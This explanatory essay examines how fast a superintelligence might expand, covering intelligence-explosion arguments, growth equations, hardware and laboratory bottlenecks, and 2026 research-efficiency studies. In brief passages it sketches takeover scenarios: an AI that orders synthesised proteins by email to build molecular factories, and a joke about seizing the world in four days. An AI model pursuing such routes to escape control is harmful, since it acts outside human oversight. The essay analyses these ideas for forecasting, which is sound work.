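# How fast could a superintelligence expand? Faster hardware, better software, self-copying factories and nanotechnology

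## What does it mean for a superintelligence to expand rapidly?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds the best humans at almost all cognitive work, including the design of other AI systems. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described it as a mind that outperforms people by a wide margin in "virtually all domains of interest". *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) calls this definition provocative but fuzzy. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a lower bar, is AI that can do human cognitive work at a competitive cost. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence and its large effects on the world. Estimates of how long it would last range from minutes to centuries, and much of the disagreement is about what would grow and what that growth would have to wait for.

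A superintelligence could expand by doing more thinking or by gaining physical capacity, such as chips, power stations, robots and factories. To do more thinking, the same system might run faster or in more copies, or its designers might replace it with a better one. Growth in thinking and growth in physical capacity help each other, but either can happen separately. A program that needs half the computing power can immediately run in twice as many copies on the same machines. A second chip factory adds capacity even if it uses the same technology as the first.

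The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) draws a related distinction in *Can Intelligence Explode?* between an inward explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter becomes ever more efficient computers, and an outward one, in which more and more matter becomes computers of fixed efficiency. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) describe an intelligence explosion in AI research, followed by a technology explosion as AI systems doing research speed up the rest of science, and then an industrial explosion, in which the growth of physical production accelerates once machines build the machines that replace human workers.

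### Good's argument and Bostrom's ratio

The argument for rapid expansion goes back to I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better machine than people can, the better machine could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

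Three years earlier, Good (1962) had described a version of this idea in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He proposed building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton, teaching it how it was built, and asking it to design a larger and far more economical one. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. He accepted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought it "odds on" that it does not.

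The argument implies that machine intelligence would increase, but not how quickly. Its premises could all be true even if each machine took ten years to design a successor one per cent better. To conclude that there would be an explosion, we need to add something like the philosopher David Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that a given increase in a designer's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of what it can design. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats whether this holds as the central question.

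It also matters what "better" means. Bostrom separated three forms of superintelligence, which *Superintelligence 5*, part of an online reading-group guide to his book, summarises:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and does best on tasks that split into parts.
- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, somewhat as humans can do things other animals cannot.

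Bostrom thought that each form could eventually build the others, so that in the long run all three could reach the same results. In the short run their abilities differ. The reading-group guide gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side may find it only a little sooner than one. The difference depends on the task's serial depth, the number of steps that must happen one after another. When serial depth is great, extra speed helps much more than extra copies. Quality is harder to define. Hutter asks whether the faster of two programs that give identical answers is more intelligent, and the answer isn't obvious. In a world that contained only tic-tac-toe, faster computers could not improve on perfect play.

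For the pace of improvement Bostrom offered a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort going into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists that effort. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) defines it as the inverse of how responsive the system is. *Superintelligence 6*, from the same reading group, gives Bostrom's examples. Human organisations are highly recalcitrant, since people put vast effort into improving them and the world becomes only a couple of per cent more productive each year. Adding hardware to an AI project may have low recalcitrance, since a project with money can buy more.

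Bostrom expected optimisation power, the effort that goes into improving the system, to rise steeply after the "crossover", when most of that effort comes from the system itself. He classed takeoffs as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) or fast (minutes to days), and thought a moderate or fast takeoff was likely.

Crossover is a more demanding condition than it sounds, as a calculation in the reading-group guide shows. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use. Its staff spend perhaps 0.5% of their working hours searching, so the improvement saves them 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback loop is very weak, and it would become strong only if Google's products did most of the work of making Google's products.

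The ratio is true by definition, and Bostrom gave no units for its terms, so it cannot predict anything until someone specifies how optimisation power and recalcitrance behave. Benthall did this in the simplest way, by assuming that optimisation power rises linearly with the system's intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises linearly with intelligence, because the easy improvements are made first, the added effort and added difficulty eventually cancel out and growth becomes linear. Both curves are consistent with Good's argument.

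### How a feedback loop grows, or stops

Economists usually write such loops as a single equation, which the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord takes as a starting point. In the notation here, capability is A, k is a constant, and the exponent p measures how strongly present capability feeds into further progress:

dA/dt = k × A^p

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) shows that growth is linear when p = 0, because capability doesn't affect the pace. When p = 1, progress is proportional to capability and growth is exponential, so the doubling time stays the same. When p is above 1, growth is hyperbolic, meaning the doubling time keeps shrinking and the equation reaches infinity at a finite date. The table shows how many years each kind of growth takes to reach a given multiple of the starting level, assuming that the first doubling always takes two years and that p = 2 in the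 hyperbolic case.

| Multiple of starting level | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 14 | 6 | 3.5 |
| 16 | 30 | 8 | 3.75 |
| 1,024 | 2,046 | 20 | 3.996 |

After two years the three columns are indistinguishable. The hyperbolic column reaches infinity at year four, but Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to do that. The usual view is that a hyperbola may fit well for a while, perhaps across many orders of magnitude, before some limit slows the growth into an S-curve. Human population has followed a similar pattern. Its successive doublings since the year 0 took roughly 1,100, 660, 140, 60 and 40 years, according to *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025). Population growth has since slowed.

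One kind of loop can produce very different growth curves because each round of improvement adds capability to the search but also leaves harder improvements to find. The balance between these two effects determines the curve. Suppose an AI system improves itself by 10 points, and the improved system then looks for further gains. If it finds 5 more, then 2.5, then 1.25, the total never passes 20 and the loop dies out. If it finds 10 points every round, growth is linear. If it finds 10, then 20, then 40, growth is exponential. If the gains double like this and each round also takes half as long as the last, growth is hyperbolic.

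According to Davidson and colleagues, progress speeds up only if output more than doubles each time the total effort put in doubles, because each doubling of total effort takes twice as much new effort as the one before. Whether AI software meets this condition is disputed.

Yudkowsky illustrates the range with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Its behavior depended on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. Below 1, the reaction levels off, which corresponds to what Yudkowsky calls an intelligence fizzle. Slightly above 1, it grows at a manageable pace (an intelligence combustion, something like the growth of the world economy), and well above 1, it explodes. Yudkowsky says he isn't arguing from analogy, since uranium isn't intelligent, but the reactor does show that speed also depends on the delay between generations,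 which the equation above obscures. Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled only every two minutes because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late and the pile needed them to keep going. If prompt neutrons alone had produced the same k, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second, more than a thousand times as fast.

Ord builds a theory on this delay, which he calls the generation time. It is the time it takes to get from one AI system to the improved system that it helps to build. The standard equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every gain fed back at once, but real loops move in steps. If every step takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of steps fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite. Growth can still be far faster than exponential, but capability can become infinite at a fixed date only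 if the generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total, as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on add up to 1. Ord thinks this is highly unlikely in practice.

Ord cautions that recent models mostly use A to measure how efficiently AI systems use computing power, so an explosion in such a model is an explosion in the amount of AI labour. In Bostrom's terms, that covers growth in speed and numbers, but Ord says nobody has properly modelled growth in quality.

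### Bottlenecks

A project rarely consists of thinking alone. The standard way to work out how much this matters is Amdahl's law, after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, who made the point in 1967 about computers with many processors. If a fraction f of a job becomes s times faster and the rest stays as it was, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, with 90 spent on thinking and 10 on building and testing a prototype. If the thinking becomes 1,000 times faster, those 90 weeks shrink to about 15 hours, but the prototype still takes 10 weeks, so the whole project runs only 9.9 times as fast. Making the thinking a million times faster would barely help, because the prototype work limits the overall speedup to a factor of 10. If thinking had made up 99% of the work, the same thousandfold gain would have sped the project up about 91 times. The overall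 speedup therefore depends heavily on the share of the work that isn't accelerated, which is often hard to estimate before someone has removed everything else.

The writer Kevin Kelly objected to the idea of fast takeoffs, arguing that slower processes would soon limit the gains from faster thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that physical labour, laboratory equipment and experiments that must run in sequence, such as human drug trials, would hold research back. But they argue that research could come to depend on these less. With abundant AI thinking, researchers could put what would now be millions of years of work into choosing the most informative experiments, replace some experiments with simulations, and learn more from old data. Fields that need few experiments, such as mathematics, could also advance much faster than medicine.

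Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input, such as research labour, can replace another, such as computing power. Amdahl's law describes the pessimistic case, in which extra thinking cannot replace any of the time spent waiting.

### Five routes, and what each has to wait for

Writers have proposed five main ways a superintelligence might expand, some with much longer delays than others. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives estimates of several of these delays as of early 2025.

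- Faster thought means running an existing mind at higher speed. The mind itself waits for very little, but it has to wait for everything outside it: a reply from a person, a delivery, the result of an experiment.
- Better software means improving the algorithms and training methods while the stock of chips stays the same. The main delay is training a new model, at about three months, although adjustments to a model after its initial training take much less.
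- Better and more numerous chips come more slowly. A factory can begin printing a new design within weeks, but matching the existing stock of AI chips would take about a year, new manufacturing technology takes months to install, and a new chip factory takes years to build.
- Factories that build factories would extend the same loop to mines, power stations and robots. They must wait for construction and for the machines that make the machines, and estimates of how quickly such an industry could double vary widely.
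- Molecular manufacturing is a proposed nanotechnology that builds products by placing atoms or molecules precisely, including copies of its own machinery. It has to wait for its own invention. In a scenario that Yudkowsky sketches, an AI system emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some with a turnaround of 72 hours, and uses the resulting proteins to build the first molecular factories.

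Davidson and colleagues consider a takeoff within minutes, hours or days very unlikely because of the three months of training and limits on computing power. They expect the delays to shrink as AI improves, since better systems could train their successors sooner and find quicker ways to build a chip factory. Ord guesses that a period of faster-than-exponential growth would end roughly when nobody can shorten the loop any further.

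## What would a mind gain by thinking faster?

A neuron in the human brain fires about 100 times a second. A modern processor runs through a few billion clock cycles a second, so its basic step is tens of millions of times as fast. If thought sped up by that factor, a machine could do a century of human thinking in about two minutes.

The conversion fails because the two kinds of step do very different amounts of work. A brain has roughly 10^14 synapses (connections between neurons), many of which operate at once. Each circuit on a chip does something like a single multiplication per clock cycle. A computer that imitated a brain would need a vast number of these operations for every moment of thought, and would spend much of its time moving data between them.

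The output speed of today's language models is a more useful measure. They write in tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word, and each token depends on the ones before it. People talk at around 150 words a minute, or a little over 3 tokens a second. The leading large models of late 2025, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, wrote very roughly 50 to 150 tokens a second, which is 15 to 45 times as fast as speech. Specialised hardware is faster. In May 2025 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis measured Meta's Llama 4 Maverick at 2,522 tokens a second on Cerebras chips and 1,038 on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a smaller coding model that writes more than 1,000 tokens a second on Cerebras hardware, about 300 times as fast as speech.

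A model's writing speed is only a rough guide to how fast it thinks. It may need thousands of tokens to work out something a person sees at a glance, but only seconds to answer a question that would take a person a day of reading.

### What holds back the speed of one model

Fetching numbers from memory is usually the slow part. The hardware has to read every model parameter used to produce a token. Llama 4 Maverick uses 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, which is 17 gigabytes at one byte each. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, reads 3.35 terabytes a second from its main memory. If a single H100 could hold the whole model, it would take about 5 milliseconds to read the parameters for each token, so it could write at most about 200 tokens a second for one user, however fast its arithmetic.

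Spreading the model over eight chips raises that ceiling to about 1,600 tokens a second, because each chip reads only its own share. But the chips then have to exchange results. A large model passes each token through about 100 layers, one after another, and a common way of splitting the work needs two exchanges per layer. If each exchange takes 5 millionths of a second, the exchanges alone take a thousandth of a second per token, which caps the speed at 1,000 tokens a second. Distance adds to the delay, since light in a fibre takes half a millionth of a second to cross a 100-metre hall, and in that time a 3-gigahertz processor goes through 1,500 cycles.

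Cerebras gets around much of this by building chips the size of a dinner plate and storing the parameters on the chip, which can read them thousands of times as fast as an H100 reads its memory. Yet the measured speed was only about two and a half times Blackwell's, so memory can't be the only limit. Another way to speed up generation is to have a small model predict several tokens ahead and the large one check them all together.

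Speed also costs money. The hardware normally reads a model's parameters once and uses them for many customers' tokens at the same time, so serving one customer faster means sharing the hardware among fewer people. When Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it charged six times the usual price for up to 2.5 times the speed. It is easier to use more chips to run more copies of a model than to make one copy think faster.

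Yudkowsky had reached a similar view by 2013. At seventeen he used to ask what would happen to Moore's law, which he took to mean that computing speeds double every eighteen months, once computers were doing the research. Sixteen years later he no longer expected hardware speed to be a key factor, partly because the serial speed of processors had barely risen since 2004. He put more weight on software, because a human-designed AI would probably use far more steps per thought than it needed. He couldn't rule out that the first advanced AI would already occupy so much of the world's hardware that nobody could quickly speed it up. But he pointed out that a system needing that much hardware would probably have poor algorithms, and so more to gain from better ones.

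### Some discoveries have to wait for others

Yudkowsky argues that much of human progress has had great serial depth, meaning that many discoveries depended on earlier ones. He describes time as an economic resource that allows events to happen one after another. Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same moment as the internal combustion engine, or the transistor before someone discovered electricity. On this account, the twenty-first century differs from the eleventh mostly because of a long chain of discoveries that people could not have made in parallel.

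Yudkowsky cites the hundred-step rule from neuroscience. Because neurons fire only about 100 times a second, anything a person does in one second can involve at most about 100 steps in sequence, even if billions of neurons take part in each step. Computers can run far more steps in sequence, and he estimates that a 2013 processor could run about 10^14 operations one after another in a day. By comparison, a conversation with one remark every five seconds for the last 150,000 years would contain about 10^12 remarks.

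Suppose a field needs 20 discoveries, each of which takes a year of thought and can't be started until the one before it is finished. One researcher needs 20 years. A hundred researchers may make each discovery a little sooner, because one of them gets lucky, but they still have to make the discoveries in order. One researcher who thinks 100 times as fast finishes in 73 days.

Yudkowsky thinks real research often looks like this, because organisations seem unable to speed up progress by hiring more people. Intel could have afforded many more researchers, but it did not double their number to produce new chips twice as fast. This suggests to him that Intel expected its best future discoveries to build on ones it hadn't made yet. (Carl Shulman, who commented on a draft, suggested that Intel might also have been waiting for discoveries made elsewhere.) Yudkowsky also believes that science as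 a whole advanced about as much from 1930 to 1970 as from 1970 to 2010, despite a huge increase in the number of scientists. He admits that this is an impression, and that he knows most fields only from a distance.

A smaller example is the 1999 chess match that Garry Kasparov played over the internet against a World Team, which chose its moves by vote. About 5,000 people voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its strongest members could have alone, but Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. He was reading the team's online discussions, however, so the match is weaker evidence than it looks.

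The value of speed depends on why the crowd did badly. If the problem has a long chain of steps, a million copies of an AI system will have to wait for each step to finish, just as people do, and only speed will help. If the crowd did badly because people communicate through slow speech, take decades to train and defend old ideas until they retire, copies of an AI system could do much better, because a skill that one copy learns can go to all the others. Yudkowsky favours the second explanation for most of science. That explanation weakens the case for speed in particular but strengthens the case for rapid expansion overall.

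### The wait for the outside world

A fast thinker experiences the outside world as slow. To find the subjective length of a delay, multiply it by the speed-up:

| Speed-up | A ten-minute reply | A three-day delivery | A one-year experiment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 1 month | 10 years |
| 100 | 17 hours | 10 months | 100 years |
| 1,000 | 1 week | 8 years | 1,000 years |
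| 1,000,000 | 19 years | 8,200 years | 1 million years |

Yudkowsky jokes about an AI system that takes over the world in four days and complains that it had to wait 20,000 subjective years for a parcel of proteins. Those numbers imply thinking nearly two million times faster. The joke also illustrates the main objection to speed, that thinking faster doesn't make the parcel arrive sooner.

In considering this objection, Yudkowsky notes that sensors and mechanical hands have improved more slowly than computers. If those trends continued and computers did the research, the fast researchers would soon spend most of their time waiting for clumsy robots to finish experiments. This would affect some fields much more than others. Astronomers share a few expensive telescopes, so if they all thought twice as fast, they would be "twice as frustrated about telescope time as at present". Particle physicists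 wait for accelerators in the same way. Pure mathematicians need almost nothing except their own thoughts, so they would gain nearly the full benefit.

Yudkowsky first replies that today's equipment is designed for the speed of today's brains. Nobody can buy a researcher a faster brain, so there has been little reason to build an instrument that works faster than its user can think. If thinking became cheap and fast, a sensible investor would put money into whatever was now slowest. As evidence that thought is often the slow part today, he points out that most laboratories close at night. If instruments were the bottleneck, it would be absurd to leave them idle while the researchers slept, and astronomers and particle physicists do schedule every minute of their machines' time.

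Laboratories closing at night is a good argument that research has some slack, but the slack is limited. A laboratory that works eight hours a day can triple its hours by never closing, but after that it needs more or faster machines. Experiments also continue after the building closes. Cells keep dividing and mice keep ageing overnight, and researchers often go home because there is nothing to do until morning, so a laboratory's opening hours don't show how long the underlying processes take.

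Yudkowsky himself raises another difficulty, which is that even if all the money goes to better instruments, building them takes much longer than rewriting a program. He compares this wait to the delayed neutrons that kept the reaction in Fermi's reactor slow. The wait would hold back a rapid takeoff as long as there are real limits to what a mind can achieve by thinking without new data or without the power to act.

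He answers that those limits may be further away than they seem, because people make poor use of the data they already have. A superintelligence in the thirteenth century might need a long time to build advanced tools, but it would need much less in a world that already has protein synthesis, cameras that resolve a trillionth of a second and huge stores of past measurements. He suggests imagining an entire civilisation in a box with a slow internet connection, rather than a lonely spirit trapped in a statue. That civilisation would draw every inference it could from each piece of data and look for the quickest way to get better tools for acting on the physical world. His example is solving protein structure by thought alone and going from there to nanotechnology. He concludes that a fast AI system might well spend time waiting on the physical world, but that the total wait might not look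 very long from outside.

Part of this has since come true. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the structures of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods, which had often taken months or years per protein. Analysis of old data therefore replaced a great deal of new laboratory work, but only because experimenters had spent decades collecting the large set of known structures that AlphaFold 2 learned from.

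Old data has another weakness. Yudkowsky mentions in a footnote that a learner who can ask questions may learn much faster than one who only sees answers to questions that others chose. For example, if a material fails above an exact temperature that could be any of a million settings, a researcher who chooses each test based on the last result can halve the range every time and find the setting in 20 tests. Someone with only random old results might need about a million of them to be equally sure.

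However, those 20 tests have to run one after another. If each takes a week, the clever researcher needs 20 weeks, while someone with a million test rigs could try every setting at once and finish in one week. With about 1,000 rigs, it would take two weeks. Careful thought can therefore greatly reduce the number of experiments without reducing the time they take, and shortening the time as well requires a lot of equipment.

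### Mathematics and the laboratory in 2026

If the objection is right, AI should have advanced mathematics faster than the experimental sciences, and by late 2026 it clearly had. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), in the newsletter Understanding AI, reported that Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, found with Anthropic's AI, Claude. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, since 1859. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

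No drug could go from idea to confirmation in a day. Zitnik (2026) argues in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that AI can work faster in mathematics and the search for better programs because a computer can check each candidate solution immediately and with almost no effort. An AI system can therefore generate huge numbers of candidates and keep the ones that work. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer. The journalist Peter Hall makes the same comparison with proteins in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. A computer can check a proof against formal rules, but to check a prediction of what a protein does, somebody has to make the protein and test it in a living system.

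*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, they reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk. Some 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the previous two years.

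These figures fit the first step of the objection, but they are weaker evidence than they appear. The researchers recruited respondents through online panels, which may have attracted heavy users of AI. They also didn't measure the quality of the hypotheses waiting to be tested, as Codreanu told Gamble (2026) in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*. Discovery could speed up even as the list of untested ideas grows, if laboratories test as many as before but choose better ones. Experiments are an important bottleneck, but only about a quarter of the scientists named physical experiments or data collection as their main constraint, rising to nearly a third in the physical sciences and engineering.

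Checking the AI's work also takes time. Nearly half of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of that time verifying its output. This share was highest in the health and life sciences, where verification often requires another laboratory experiment. Fields that work entirely on computers can test hypotheses without physical experiments, though Codreanu told Gamble that they still run short of computing power and good data.

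Yudkowsky's reply predicts that money will flow towards the slow part. Automated laboratories exist, but James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that they mostly handle some kinds of chemistry and can be prohibitively expensive. Work with animals is much harder to automate. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also describes experimental validation as costly and slow. In drug discovery, its example, AI can propose new molecules in bulk, but people still have to run the clinical trials. The prediction may still prove right, because two or three years is a short time to rebuild the world's laboratories, and investors had little reason to try before AI began producing more ideas than scientists could test.

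*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study of academics on one of its ChatGPT plans, reports that 98% of those surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. But reading and writing together made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Even some very bold forecasts leave room for slow experiments. MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI will fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. That would transform medicine, but it is only about a tenfold speed-up, and AI systems already write much more than ten times as fast as people talk.

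### Can better thinking mean fewer experiments?

The hopeful argument depends on how much experimenting a good thinker can avoid. Until recently, nobody had measured this directly for AI systems. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured it for AI research, where each experiment is a training run that uses chip time.

Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight open-ended research problems, such as choosing training data or making a model resist attacks. The AI system being tested could only propose experiments and interpret the results. A separate coding agent, the same in every run, carried out the experiments on a single H100 chip. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of chip time. They also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, who worked with the same coding agent under the same limits. They used the best human attempt on each problem as the standard.

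The best system, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it typically needed less than half as much chip time to reach the same result. GPT-4, from 2023, was 0.03 times as efficient. The efficiency of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. The quality of their final results has doubled about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration.

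Because the experiments ran one at a time, this reduces waiting time, which is what a fast thinker needs most. In the earlier example of a 100-week project, the 10 weeks of building and testing limited the overall speed-up to 9.9. If better choices also cut those weeks by a factor of 2.3, the overall speed-up rises to about 22.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether the same model does better if it thinks more between experiments. They made Claude Opus 5.0 keep working until it had either written at least 200,000 tokens or received the result of its current experiment. It used the time to search the literature more widely, write down numerical predictions and decide in advance when to abandon a test. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, but the interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may be no real effect. Efficiency did rise across all four levels of thinking they tried. Extra thought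 seems to replace some experiments, but only to a modest extent at this level of ability.

Part of the skill is predicting results, since researchers can skip experiments whose results they can predict. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments and compared them with a naive guess that each score would be the same as last time. The best models closed about half the gap between the naive guess's error and the lowest error that random variation allows. On the current trend, models would close 90% of the gap by about October 2030.

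There are good reasons to doubt that the figure of 2.3 applies to science in general. The problems were easy to score, usually in under ten minutes, and every attempt ran on one chip. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of Opus 5.0 fell by about half, although four problems are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. The models also judged noise worse than the best humans did. Those experts first measured how much results varied by chance and then ignored any improvement smaller than that, while one leading model rarely repeated an experiment. In a chemistry laboratory, a researcher with that habit could waste months on a false lead.

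None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the literature, and none of the human ones did either. Combining known methods was therefore enough to do well on these problems, and the result doesn't show that the models were less inventive than the experts. Nobody has measured how efficient the models would be on problems where combining known methods isn't enough.

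TasteVal also gives the researcher a problem to solve, but choosing a good problem may save more time than solving one efficiently. The evidence on choosing problems is less favourable to AI. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the experts' choice 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, and the paper estimates that another human researcher would agree 77% of the time. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading scholar's published work but mostly failed to choose better questions.

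It isn't clear that a mind could learn which experiments are worth running just by thinking. According to the essay *Research is exploration*, this judgment comes from experience of earlier experiments, whether first-hand or through textbooks and colleagues, and it goes out of date as science advances. If so, an AI system that moved quickly into unfamiliar science would have to keep running experiments, because its judgment would also go out of date quickly.

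## What happens when AI designs and makes the chips it runs on?

An AI system can think only as fast as its chips allow, and for now people lead the design of those chips. If AI systems took over that work, each generation of faster chips would help them design the next one sooner. Ray Solomonoff put this loop into equations in 1985, and Yudkowsky later gave it a simpler form. In both versions, computing power becomes infinite within a few years or decades, but neither includes the time it takes to build a factory.

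### Solomonoff's equations

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, starts from the day when machines can do the work of human computer scientists. He uses c for the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and x for the computing power a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the yearly spending on artificial researchers. When R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as all human computer scientists have.

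dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

In the first equation, money buys artificial researchers, and it buys more of them as computing gets cheaper. In the second, the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff assumed that human researchers alone would halve the price every four years, which makes A equal to ln 2 ÷ 4, or 0.1733. Dividing one equation by the other gives x in terms of c, which leaves a single equation:

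dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

Because of the squared term, a large community that doubles in size grows about four times as fast. For any positive R, c becomes infinite at a finite date, which we can find by integrating 1 ÷ (R + A(c² − 1)/2) from c = 1 to infinity. Solomonoff's published figures are slightly too high:

| Yearly spending (R) | Years to infinity, Solomonoff | Years to infinity, exact |
| --- | --- | --- |
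| 1 | 4.62 | 4.52 |
| 0.1 | 11.11 | 11.00 |
| 0.01 | 21.51 | 21.38 |

If spending is a hundredth as much, the infinity takes less than five times as long to arrive, because human researchers keep making computers cheaper in the meantime.

Solomonoff thought R = 0.1 was realistic. He guessed that hardware equal to a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 such machines would have cost $100 billion. Forty years of falling prices would bring that down to about $100 million in 2025, and someone spending $10 million a year from then on would reach the infinity in 2036. The community would double after 5.3 years, then reach ten times its original size after 9.8 years and a hundred times after 10.9, about six weeks before the infinity. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, but he thought growth by a factor of at least 100 was very likely.

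The second equation is the weaker one. It implies that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Yudkowsky doubted this, asking why Intel didn't simply hire more people. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the research effort behind Moore's law had grown about 18-fold since the early 1970s, while the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling roughly every two years. Solomonoff's equation implies that progress should have become 18 times as fast. As an afterthought, he gave a reason to think machines would do better than this record: the parts of one large machine could share all their information, so its output might rise faster than its size.

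### Researchers who run on their own chips

Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) makes the researchers faster instead of more numerous. It starts with the 18-month doubling time of Moore's law and asks whether those are months on the calendar or months of work. For human engineers the two are the same, so past data can't tell us. They would come apart if the engineers were themselves software running on the chips they designed. Let y be the total time the researchers have experienced. Computer speed grows as e^y, and the researchers run at that speed, so

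dy/dt = e^y

The solution is y = −ln(C − t), which becomes infinite when the calendar time t reaches a constant C. If a doubling takes 18 months at the researchers' original speed, the second takes 9 months because they are then working twice as fast, the third takes 4.5, and the infinite series adds up to 36 months. This sum assumes that the researchers move to new chips only when a doubling is complete. If every small improvement speeds them up immediately, as in the equation, the total is 18 ÷ ln 2, or about 26 months.

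Chips might also become harder to improve. Yudkowsky recalls asking the futurist Ray Kurzweil in 2001 why his chart showed Moore's law continuing at the same pace even after computers became a billion times as powerful as a brain. Kurzweil suggested, on the spot, that the difficulty might rise at the same rate as the researchers' ability. Yudkowsky thought this would be a strange coincidence, because improving chips would have to become much harder just as AI systems started to work on it.

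Bloom and colleagues' estimate of an 18-fold rise in research effort over about 21 doublings implies that each doubling needed roughly 14% more research than the one before. If the researchers also doubled in speed each time, every doubling would take 57% as long as the last, and all the doublings together would take 42 months instead of 36. Difficulty that keeps rising at its past rate would therefore delay the explosion by only six months. Rising difficulty would prevent the explosion only if each doubling needed at least twice as much research as the one before.

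The essay also considers what would happen if chips stopped improving for a while. Suppose the next advance takes ten years of research at human speed. If the stall comes after three doublings, the researchers run eight times as fast, so it lasts 15 months. After eight doublings, it lasts two weeks. Their speed stays constant during the stall, then starts to climb again.

That result depends on Yudkowsky's explicit assumption that the researchers' robots and instruments speed up along with their thoughts. If some part of the work takes a fixed time, computing speed no longer reaches infinity in a finite time. For example, suppose each generation of chips doubles computing speed, and the first takes 12 months of thinking and 12 months of physical tests that can't be sped up. As the researchers think faster, successive generations take 24, 18, 15 and 13.5 months, but never less than 12. Growth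 ends up as an ordinary exponential with a doubling time of one year.

Yudkowsky called his own scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic". It moves a whole human economy onto computers without explaining how, and assumes that people use the new technology only for speed. In practice, people would copy the best researchers as computing became cheaper, and somebody would try to make the simulated minds more intelligent. He thought the model left out the interesting part of the problem, which was smarter minds. By 2013 he thought it was pointless to forecast AI from charts of Moore's law, because better algorithms keep changing what a given amount of computing power can do.

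### Speed and intelligence can grow separately

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) calls this kind of loop a speed explosion and distinguishes it from Good's intelligence explosion. Either could happen without the other. A society of simulated people might run a million times as fast as ours without its members being cleverer than we are, and machines might become steadily more intelligent without getting faster.

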